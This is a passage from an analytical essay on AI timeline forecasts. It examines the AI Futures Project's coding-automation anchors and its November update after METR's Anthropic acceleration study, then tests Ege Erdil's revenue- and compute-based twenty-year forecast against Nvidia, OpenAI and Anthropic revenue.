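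| Requirement and first doubling time | Months to AC if doublings take equally long | Months to AC if each takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| Three years, 5.5 months | 66 | 39 |
| Three years, 4 months | 48 | 29 |
| One year, 4 months | 42 | 27 |

With steady doublings, the faster doubling time brings the date forward by about 18 months and the lower requirement by about 6. Applying the lower requirement first makes the split about 16 and 9, with the same total apart from rounding. So roughly three-quarters of the change comes from the trend, which Kokotajlo had measurements for, and the rest comes from his impression of one model.

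However, 42 months from April 2026 is October 2029, more than a year later than Kokotajlo's median. This calculation leaves out faster-than-exponential growth. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the tenth takes only about a month and a half, and all the doublings together take 27 months, which gives July 2028. The 10% comes from the April 2025 models rather than from Kokotajlo's 2026 settings, so the close match with his mid-2028 median is partly luck. The AI Futures Model also includes AI's contribution to research, which shortens the later doublings further.

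If growth accelerates instead of staying steady, the faster doubling time accounts for about 11 months of the shift and the lower requirement for only about 2, because the lower requirement removes the last doublings, which are the quickest. Kokotajlo's actual median moved by about 18 months, between the 24 months calculated with steady growth and the 13 months calculated with accelerating growth.

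### Three anchors in August

METR's chart was nearing the limit of what it could measure by the time the group adopted its faster trend. In early April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. By July, Wiblin was saying that the best models had reached the top of the range METR could measure.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had deeper objections to relying on the time-horizon trend. They explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate, and the predictions vary enormously depending on how much it does.

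The AI Futures Model has to estimate how much effective compute an AC requires. The group picks a measure that grows as AI improves, which they call an anchor, guesses its value when an AC arrives, and extrapolates. In August they added coding uplift (how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies) and the leading AI company's annual revenue as anchors alongside the time horizon.

For the revenue anchor, they fitted a curve relating revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year, so continuing the trend would mean tenfold revenue growth every year. The group expected growth to slow and chose five- to sevenfold as its current rate. Tying revenue to capability instead of time allows the forecast to reflect a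 slowdown in data-centre construction, or AI speeding up research. The weakness is that revenue also depends on factors such as profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

The AI Futures Project gave uplift the most weight. Uplift's growth looks closer to a steady exponential than the time horizon's does, so the forecast depends less on an argument about acceleration. The uplift required for AC is also easier to estimate. Lifland's April 2025 range for the required time horizon spanned almost 14 doublings, while Kokotajlo's two estimates of the uplift at AC, 20x and 32x, are less than one doubling apart. But uplift is harder to measure than time horizons, and the quality of the uplift data matters a lot.

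### The uplift model

An engineer whom AI doesn't help at all has an uplift of 1, so the group extrapolates the part above 1. If *u₀* is today's uplift, *u* is the uplift at AC and *d* is the time it takes (uplift − 1) to double, then

months until AC = d × log₂((u − 1) / (u₀ − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a multiplier of 2x in August 2026, a multiplier of 20x at AC, and a doubling time of 5 months for the part of the multiplier above 1. That part must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so AC would arrive in May 2028.

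His forecast in the same post was November 2027, half a year earlier. The full model accounts for AI research speeding up and for the doubling time getting shorter as AI takes over more kinds of coding task. It also calculates the uplift at AC instead of taking it as an input, and gets 32x in the median case. Kokotajlo used 20x in the simple version because AI can do coding tasks less efficiently than people, which the full model leaves out. Using 32x in the simple model would delay its forecast date by less than four months.

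A commenter on the post asked how a speed-up can show that a company no longer needs its programmers. Engineers could become 20 times faster and still be needed for one essential step. In the full model, the group assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, so the last human steps disappear at some level of capability. That's plausible, but data on how quickly people work today can't confirm that AI will be able to do the final tasks.

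### Checking the inputs

The most uncertain input is today's uplift. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as something like a lower bound because METR had found an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x in a study published in February 2026. METR's earlier trial, in 2025, had found that AI slowed developers down. METR thought the new numbers were too low, since developers who found AI useful were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it.

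Anthropic's April survey of its own staff about Claude Mythos Preview was at the other extreme, with a geometric mean of 4x. Greenblatt also privately gave Kokotajlo an estimate of 1.7x for AI research work in general. The table shows how much the simple model's result changes when only today's uplift is varied.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x (low end of METR's study) | 8.9 | April 2030 |
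| 1.2x (high end of METR's study) | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2x (Kokotajlo) | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4x (Anthropic's survey) | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The METR rows are a little unfair because they apply a February result to August. If uplift was 1.2x in February and grew at Kokotajlo's rate after that, the AC would arrive in November 2028. Even so, the published measurements are compatible with dates two and a half years apart.

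Kokotajlo took the doubling time from Anthropic's surveys too. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the part above 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was unusually far above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

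He conceded that the staff probably exaggerate, but argued that only a growing exaggeration would affect the doubling time. This works if people inflate the part of the multiplier above 1 by the same factor each time. But the surveys weren't alike. The 1.25x was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, and the 4x was a geometric mean from a later survey. The starting value is also so close to 1 that small errors matter. If it had been 1.5x, the rise to 4x would have been 2.6 doublings instead of 3.6. Five months looks like a reasonable hedge, but the evidence for it is much thinner than for METR's time horizons.

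OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, reported what researchers said they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, an uplift of about 1.7x. The question was hypothetical and about research in general, but it made people weigh AI against something they value. The resulting uplift is close to Greenblatt's estimate and far below Anthropic's 4x.

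The sharpest objection concerned AI's performance on real work. In September the writer Ramez Naam argued, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that OpenAI's own figures on real research tasks were roughly flat and showed no explosion. In November, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he put the 80% time horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. METR's timings come from people who don't know the code, which might explain a tenfold gap, but Naam pointed out that this leaves much of the difference unexplained. He also found that the gap was growing.

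His comparison is a serious problem for the time horizon anchor but bears less directly on uplift. An agent that fails one task in five can still save an engineer a lot of time if the failures are easy to spot. OpenAI's November figures also make it hard to describe the year as a whole as "flat". Between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October rates still imply a 50% horizon of only a few hours, well short of the 16 hours or more on METR's tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

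Part of the disagreement is about which tasks to count. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's suite. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it estimates a horizon a half to a third as long as METR's, and that gap doesn't seem to be growing quickly. Naam's gap is much larger, although he used an 80% success rate and extrapolated METR's trend. By either estimate, AI does better on benchmark tasks than on the work that an AC would have to take over.

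### Grading reality against the scenario

The group also compared the pace of real events with the pace predicted in AI 2027. They estimated the rate of progress on each prediction and combined the results. In the April update, they estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the estimate was 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them.

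The scenario started in April 2025, and the group counted its AC as arriving at the start of 2027, 1.75 years later. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the AC would take 2.33 years and arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. The full range of 70–90% gives dates between March 2027 (at 90%) and October 2027 (at 70%).

The grading has limits. For the August version, the group dropped older predictions about benchmarks and computing power and began scoring companies' public and internal research speed-ups separately, so the rise from 65% partly reflects these changes in scoring. The average also combines predictions that matter for automation with others that matter much less. In the earlier scoring, the research speed-up had reached only about 17% of the predicted value, while benchmark scores and data-centre construction kept the average up. The speed-up scored badly partly because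 the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its value at the start of the scenario. Their largest miss was on how prominent AI would be with the public, which has little to do with how quickly AI improves.

Some of the scenario's predictions can't be measured as a pace of progress. For mid-2026, the scenario describes China merging its AI projects and making computing power a national priority. The AI Futures Project judged that this had not happened. It also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the level of security that the scenario gives OpenBrain by then.

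The extrapolation assumes that real progress will continue at the same fraction of the scenario's pace. But most of the acceleration in AI 2027 comes after the period the group could grade. Even if AI did nothing to speed up AI research, progress could match the early chapters reasonably well and then fall far behind.

### What the August forecasts were

Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave him nearly the same AC date. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results, and the agreement made him more confident. He accepted the model's date but moved it one month earlier, to November 2027, because of the scenario grading.

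The agreement is some evidence, but the three methods aren't independent. The same person chose the inputs for all three, and they all use the same projection of how effective compute will grow. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had also looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift inputs.

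Lifland started from a similar model, but his forecast was more than two years later than Kokotajlo's, partly because he added time for undiscovered mistakes in the model. In April 2025 he had predicted a later date for the superhuman coder than his model gave, and he now thought the later date looked better. His adjustment was smaller this time because the new model had been tested more. He also suspected that progress would be slowed by a shortage of good training data, a factor the model doesn't treat separately.

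Halstead published his own forecast for the first time. His model gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but he reduced these to 60% and 80% because they seemed overconfident. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, an evaluation group, moved him toward higher probabilities. They suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

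| Forecaster | 10% chance of AC by | Median | 90% chance of AC by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early ends of these forecasts are within five months of each other, but the late ends are forty years apart. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an AC by April 2030, while Lifland gave little better than even odds. All three forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

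The group said its dates were slightly earlier than before. Kokotajlo's had moved seven or eight months earlier since April, and Lifland's about five. The update combined new anchors, corrected model code and new data, so those months can't be cleanly divided between better evidence and a changed method.

### The November update

Less than three months later, the same people brought their forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. In November the group also gave TED-AI, which they now described as AI that can automate all white-collar work, a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

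The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August and October, METR's researchers studied data on Anthropic's training methods and computing power use, saw results from unreleased models and interviewed staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

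If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, the figure Lifland and colleagues used. That figure put the world five months ahead of AI 2027, whereas in August they had thought it was behind. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. A 1.7x speed-up in progress also requires much more than a 1.7x uplift for employees, because experiments limit the pace of research however quickly people write the code.

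They then forecast the SAR in several ways.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extending recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending employees' own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only the AI Futures Model runs that match METR's 1.7x | February 2027 |

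The February date deserves the least trust. The forecasters kept the original model and discarded the simulations that didn't show a 1.7x speed-up, which left a small set of extreme runs. When something happens that a model gave a very low probability, the model may be wrong, and its extreme runs may be a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked into why the model failed but reached no strong conclusions. The straight-line extrapolation of research taste is simpler and easier to check, and it gives a date in 2027 without any further acceleration.

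### How strong is METR's evidence?

METR's study was much better evidence than another survey of enthusiastic employees, because outsiders had examined Anthropic's data. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't examine it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to say by how much. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who wrote that the METR report "is missing too much".

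According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. It added that the estimate could be too low if automating more of the research speeds progress up further. In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated their own speed-up at about 12x, double their estimate for an earlier model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. These are also reasons to doubt the April survey behind Kokotajlo's uplift inputs.

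It is also unclear whether the rest of the industry has accelerated in the same way. The Russian outlet iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI has progressed by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the ECI. Epoch estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since late 2024. The two series aren't identical, but OpenAI's rate is far from double Epoch's estimate. Naam argued that much of Anthropic's visible acceleration was a company catching up with the frontier. He cited the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain a good part of it. METR's evidence against computing power as the cause covers only training compute, so spending on other things could still matter.

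Much of the answer depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looks only at public models can see one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but he thinks the internal models rule out that reading. He also notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, so the AI 2027 authors weren't the only forecasters surprised by the result.

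Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the November update but thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, but not by much, in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thought people making large updates should have made many of them months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration publicly all along.

METR published more evidence ten days after the update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models on longer and more open-ended tasks. Jurkovic, Lifland's co-author on the April 2025 timelines forecast, contributed to it. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker on work that called for judgement.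 They were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design new AI evaluations, which its staff do as part of their job, and the staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

These were public models, so Anthropic's internal models may do better. But designing a useful evaluation is much closer to what an SAR has to do than fixing code that comes with a test is, and P-Zero's encouraging result on research taste came from tasks with checkable answers. A 2027 date requires AI to close that gap within about a year.

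## How did Ege Erdil arrive at twenty years, and has his revenue trend held?

Erdil based his twenty-year forecast mostly on how much the AI industry earns and how much it would have to earn if AI did all remote work. In his April 2025 essay, he argued that people who expect automation soon are extending some trend, usually without saying which. No benchmark tracks how close AI is to doing all remote work, and extending the trend in workers' share of US income would put automation a century or more away. He thought people were extrapolating from how impressive AI seems, and nobody knows how impressive a system has to be before it can do most people's jobs.

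Erdil chose the revenue of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Nvidia reports results every quarter and sells to large technology companies and other data-centre owners as well as to AI developers.

### The $20 trillion target

To extend the revenue trend to full automation of remote work, Erdil had to estimate how much revenue AI would generate at that point. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and 46% of that, or about $7.4 trillion a year, goes to jobs people can do from home. The US is roughly a quarter of the world economy, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. He cut this to $20 trillion because remote jobs make up a smaller share of wages in most other countries.

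Erdil estimates that the world spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024. Reaching $20 trillion would take 200-fold growth, or 7.6 doublings. At one doubling a year, that takes between seven and eight years, which is the result Erdil got by extending Nvidia's growth with no slowdown.

He didn't expect growth to hold up that well. Since early 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, Nvidia's annualized revenue (the quarter's revenue times four) had risen in roughly a straight line, by about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion, which he considered much too pessimistic. So he picked a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% every time revenue doubles, rather than halving as it does with straight-line growth.

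Erdil used the internet as his precedent. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average during the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Then the dotcom boom ended and growth slowed about tenfold. After inflation, revenue has doubled at most twice since 2000.

If the growth rate falls by a fraction *f* with each doubling, every doubling takes *r* = 1/(1 − *f*) times as long as the one before. When the first takes *T* years, *n* doublings take

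T × (rⁿ − 1) / (r − 1) years.

If *f* is 30%, each doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the last. If revenue starts at $100 billion and first doubles in one year, it reaches $20 trillion after 33 years. It takes 18 years if *f* is 20%, and 11 years if *f* is 10%.

Erdil overstated his case when he wrote that the exact 30% doesn't matter to his conclusion, because any allowance for slowing would produce multi-decade timelines. In this simple version, the growth rate has to fall by at least 22% per doubling before the total passes twenty years. His estimate of twenty years is also well short of 33, and to get it with a 30% fall, the first doubling would have to take only seven months. The estimate looks more like a judgement informed by the curve than a figure calculated from it.

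### Matching the world's brains

Erdil also reached about twenty years by assuming that an AI will at first need at least as much computation as the person it replaces, and asking when the world could supply enough.

Erdil estimates a human brain's computing power at 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second, or about 10²⁵ for everyone alive. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could do about 4 × 10²¹ per second, the equivalent of four million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, a dollar will buy 3 × 10²⁰ operations in twenty years. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 3 × 10³³ operations a year, or about 10²⁶ per second, ten times the total for all human brains.

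Erdil expected AI's speed and cost advantage over people to keep shrinking as it moved on to harder work. He thought many people expected a large advantage as soon as AI could do a task at all because they were generalising from tasks that suit computers unusually well. Evolution has optimised the brain for some abilities, such as seeing and moving, and hardly at all for others, such as arithmetic. Computers beat people most easily at the second group, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. Erdil estimated that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of online research that OpenAI's Deep Research agent does. Reasoning models already fit this trend, since they generate a great deal of text before each answer or action.

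However, the threshold is higher than his premise requires. The premise was that AI needs as much computation as the brains of the people who do remote work, but he set the threshold at ten times the computation of all human brains. He called $10 trillion an enormous amount to invest and said it was unclear whether AI would be more or less efficient than a brain, so he may have included the margin to allow for that uncertainty. At the steady growth his figures imply, AI would match the computation of all human brains four or five years before reaching his threshold.

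Like the revenue argument, this route depends on how long spending on chips can keep growing quickly. Computation has to grow 25,000-fold, from 4 × 10²¹ to 10²⁶. Raising spending from $100 billion to $10 trillion provides a factor of 100, and cheaper chips have to provide the other 250. So Erdil was assuming that spending grows by about 26% a year. If it doubled every year instead, with the same improvement in chips, computation would match all human brains in about eight years, nearly the same as his revenue extrapolation without a slowdown.

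### Why software alone got only 10%

Erdil gave about a 10% chance that a strong version of the research feedback loop that AI 2027 predicts would happen within the next decade. In this version, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled.

He doubted that research is much easier to automate than other remote work, because a researcher's job involves a lot of messy detail besides writing code and interpreting experiments. He also thought that extra researchers, human or artificial, would soon be waiting for computing power and data. Many important algorithmic improvements seem to work only at large scale, so finding them requires large experiments.

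Erdil called these arguments "not very strong", and said that if they were wrong, such an acceleration would have about a 50% chance of happening. His 10% therefore implies that he gave them only about an 80% chance of being right. He did expect explosive economic growth eventually, with AI helping to build chips, power plants and everything else. But he expected it to begin only after AI had automated much of the economy, too late to bring the automation of remote work much closer.

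### Nvidia's revenue since the essay

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, up from $96.2 billion in the previous quarter and $57.0 billion in the same quarter of 2025. The table starts from the 2025 quarter, and all its figures are annualized.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's revenue | Adding $20 billion a quarter | Doubling every year |
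|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $228 billion | $228 billion | $228 billion |
| July 2026 | $385 billion | $288 billion | $383 billion |
| October 2026 | $463 billion | $308 billion | $456 billion |

Revenue followed the doubling path almost exactly. The last quarter alone added $78 billion, about four times as much as the straight line allows.

Those figures cover only a year. Erdil's estimate of $100 billion in chip spending for 2024 allows a longer but rougher test. Nvidia's data-centre business, which makes up 93% of its sales, brought in $107.6 billion in the latest quarter, or $430 billion annualized. By then, about 2.2 years after mid-2024, yearly doubling from $100 billion would have given $460 billion and the straight line about $275 billion. Actual revenue is between the two, but much closer to doubling.

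These results may still change. Business Today's *US SEC launches probe into potential accounting issues at Nvidia* reports that Nvidia has delayed its full quarterly filing until a committee of its board completes a review. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, is examining Nvidia's accounts, according to two unnamed people cited in Business Standard's *US SEC's Nvidia probe focuses on potential accounting irregularities*. An investigation isn't evidence of wrongdoing, and nobody has said publicly which transactions it concerns. An error would have to account for a third of the latest quarter's revenue to put Nvidia back on the straight line.

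### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

The revenue of companies that sell AI reflects the work AI does more directly than chip sales do. Growth in that revenue had already led Erdil to shorten his timelines in early 2025.

Anthropic's revenue figures are firmer than OpenAI's because they come from a prospectus filed with the SEC. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) reports from the amended prospectus that Anthropic had revenue of about $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier. OpenAI is still private, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on an unnamed person for OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, which was almost three times as high as a year earlier.

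| Company | July to September 2025, annualized | July to September 2026, annualized | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $5.5 billion | $68 billion | The company's prospectus |
| OpenAI | About $14 billion, inferred from the growth rate | $40 billion | An unnamed person |

The two companies' combined revenue rose from about $20 billion to about $108 billion, more than fivefold. The sum is only approximate because the companies count revenue differently. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains that Anthropic includes everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some such sales.

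Reports of OpenAI's current annualized revenue conflict. The company told investors in September that the figure was about $50 billion. At the end of that month, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported nearly $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. However, EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) put it at about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and reported that quarterly performance was almost 20% below the company's projections. The lower figure also fits better with quarterly revenue of $10 billion.

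OpenAI's revenue was flat for two months, which is one sign of the slowing that Erdil predicted. Anthropic's growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) suggests that this slowdown could mean demand for the company's coding agent and other products is nearing saturation, although growth could also continue. Growth of 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year, so these companies can slow down a lot and still grow much faster than doubling every year.

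### What this implies for Erdil's median

Erdil wrote that he would be surprised if the AI industry's revenue kept doubling every year or faster for eight years. About a year and a half has passed since then, and the straight line has described that period badly. But he never relied on it, and his own path allowed for a good deal of early growth.

His approach can be repeated with Nvidia's current revenue of $463 billion, which has to grow 43-fold, or double 5.4 times, to reach $20 trillion. Suppose the last doubling took one year and the growth rate falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling from now on.

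| Fall in the growth rate per doubling | Years from autumn 2026 to $20 trillion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 2032 |
| 10% | 7.7 | 2034 |
| 20% | 12 | 2038 |
| 30% (Erdil's path) | 20 | 2046 |
| 50% (straight line) | 84 | 2111 |

With Erdil's 30%, the date is 2046, one year later than the 2045 he gave in the essay. So someone who still expects that much slowing can keep roughly his median, even after a year in which revenue doubled. The same calculation from the October 2025 figure gives 2055, so twelve months without slowing moved the date nine years earlier. If revenue doubles again by autumn 2027 and the slowdown starts only after that, the date becomes 2040.

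The evidence should therefore raise Erdil's roughly 30% chance of full automation within ten years, but it's harder to say by how much. The case for a slowdown always rested on what happens when young industries become large, and a trend can look steady until it breaks. Internet revenue was still about on course in 1998. Nvidia's revenue is still less than half a percent of the world economy. Three more doublings would take it to about 3.5%, and customers would have to find most of that money by spending less on something else or by producing more.

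Nvidia is planning for growth. Its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, mostly because of multiyear memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia expects to use $203 billion of this in its next financial year. These commitments make an abrupt slowdown in 2027 look less likely, though they bind Nvidia rather than its customers.

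### Is the target too high?

The table also depends on $20 trillion being the right target. Erdil set it equal to everything the world pays for remote work, which assumes that AI sellers would collect all of that money as revenue.

One reader of the essay used AI companies' revenue to calculate a different timeline. The companies were then earning about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was tripling annually. If they captured a tenth of the value of the work, full automation would correspond to $2 trillion in annual revenue, which they would reach in a little over four years at that rate. Revenue has kept up with that forecast so far. Tripling every year from $20 billion in April 2025 gives about $85 billion by the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $108 billion by then. The reader didn't consider revenue a very good way to forecast, and gave only about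 a 30% chance that growth would stay that fast until revenue reached $2 trillion.

Changing the threshold affects the forecast more than anything Nvidia has reported since the essay. Nvidia would reach a $2 trillion threshold in about two years if its revenue doubled every year, and in under four years even with Erdil's 30% slowdown.

The better target depends on how much AI costs to run, because competition tends to push prices towards costs. If an AI worker costs nearly as much as a person, as Erdil's argument about brains suggests for the early years, customers will pay something close to the old wages and $20 trillion is reasonable. If it costs a tenth as much, AI could do all of today's remote work for far less revenue, unless customers responded by buying much more of it. So the revenue argument relies on the computation argument, which rests on rough estimates of how much computation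 a brain does.

### Chip sales as a measure of automation

A commenter on Sharmake's repost of the essay called Nvidia's revenue a very bad measure of automation, because it measures the resources put into AI rather than what AI produces. Spending on chips could double every year even if no jobs were automated. The commenter had looked for hard evidence that recent AI systems were replacing labour or raising productivity, and by spring 2025 had found very little.

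Another participant in that discussion argued that the chip trend couldn't last because chip factories had been switching from other customers to AI companies, which they can do only once. On this view the trend ends between about 2027 and 2033, and if AGI hasn't arrived by then, the chance of it arriving soon afterwards falls.

Some of the 2026 figures support the complaint about inputs. Nvidia earns more than four times as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although many of its chips serve other companies. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, so investors, rather than users, are paying for much of its computing. Anthropic has signed about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and must pay for them from future sales.

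Nvidia also supports some of its own customers by backing cloud providers and guaranteeing data-centre projects that use its chips, which critics argue makes the quality of its revenue hard to judge. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said in November that Nvidia would become far more selective about such deals, Business Today reports. Over the year, sales grew by 71% to the largest cloud companies, which can mostly fund their own purchases, and by 195% to smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. If only sales to the largest cloud companies were counted, Nvidia's revenue would be doubling roughly every fifteen or sixteen months, which is slower than yearly doubling.

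Erdil had good reasons for choosing Nvidia, whose figures are public and cover the whole industry. Most of the objection also supports longer timelines. If chip sales are growing faster than chip use, less automation has happened than the trend suggests, and a collapse in investment could cause the slowdown he expected.

### Capability without revenue

People with shorter timelines have the opposite worry, that AI could become able to do most remote work long before AI revenue reflects it. Adoption takes time, and an AI company may keep its best models for its own use, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027.

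Erdil's milestone refers to deployment, so the delay belongs in his forecast. His date therefore can't be compared directly with the AI 2027 authors' dates for coding or AGI. Both forecasts could be right if AI can do every remote job in 2032 and does them all by 2045.

Erdil thought companies couldn't automate research much earlier than other jobs, which would make the delay matter less. One reader accepted that research is about as hard to automate as other remote work, but still expected it to be automated first, because AI companies will try it first and have more data and expertise for their own jobs than for others. That seems right, and Anthropic's success in selling a coding agent fits it. The revenue trend is also weak evidence on this question, because automating a company's own research improves its next model first and its sales only later.

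### Workers who are faster and smarter

Greenblatt objected that Erdil's forecast seems to leave out AIs much faster and smarter than any person. It counts AI workers roughly as if they were additional people.

He illustrated it by imagining the reverse. If the cleverest person alive were only as clever as today's median person, and everyone's brain ran fifty times slower, technology would surely advance much more slowly. So an AI that exceeds the best human by as much as the best human exceeds the median, and thinks fifty times faster, ought to speed many things up. A few hundred thousand copies would do as much work as more than ten million people, even without counting their greater intelligence or the benefit of finishing each step sooner.

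This affects the date because AI companies wouldn't need enough chips to replace everyone. They could already pay more to run a model over ten times faster. If speed is valuable in AI research, they will use scarce chips there first, and the AIs that later automate the rest of remote work may be far beyond human level. Erdil's comparison with all the world's brains would then give the wrong threshold.

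Another participant thought Greenblatt had overstated the disagreement. Erdil plainly believes that more and better labour can accelerate technology, since he expects explosive growth after broad automation, but he doesn't expect AIs to be much faster or smarter than people when they first take over remote work. He could also hold that slower researchers would hurt progress while faster ones wouldn't help much, because they would run out of computing power for experiments. That would require today's balance between researchers and computing power to be close to the point where extra thinking stops being useful, and it isn't obvious why it should be.

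The essay itself contains a partial reply. Erdil agreed that AI workers have advantages people lack. For example, a company can train one model and run any number of copies. In the long run, he expected these advantages to make AI more productive than people for the same amount of computation. But AI already had them in 2025, and he couldn't see their effect in revenue. The world's AI computing capacity was equivalent to a few million Nvidia H100 chips, and he estimated that each H100 roughly matched one human brain in computation. AI revenue per chip was about $10,000 a year, close to the world's average output per person, and it hadn't grown since ChatGPT appeared. He wouldn't have been surprised to see it fall by 2030.

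An average of this kind can't measure what AI contributes where it is most useful. Greenblatt pointed out that renting as much computation as a human brain performs cost about $2 an hour, while American workers cost between $7 and $100 an hour. The price of chips depends on their supply and their least valuable uses, so it may be a poor measure of what a fast AI researcher is worth.

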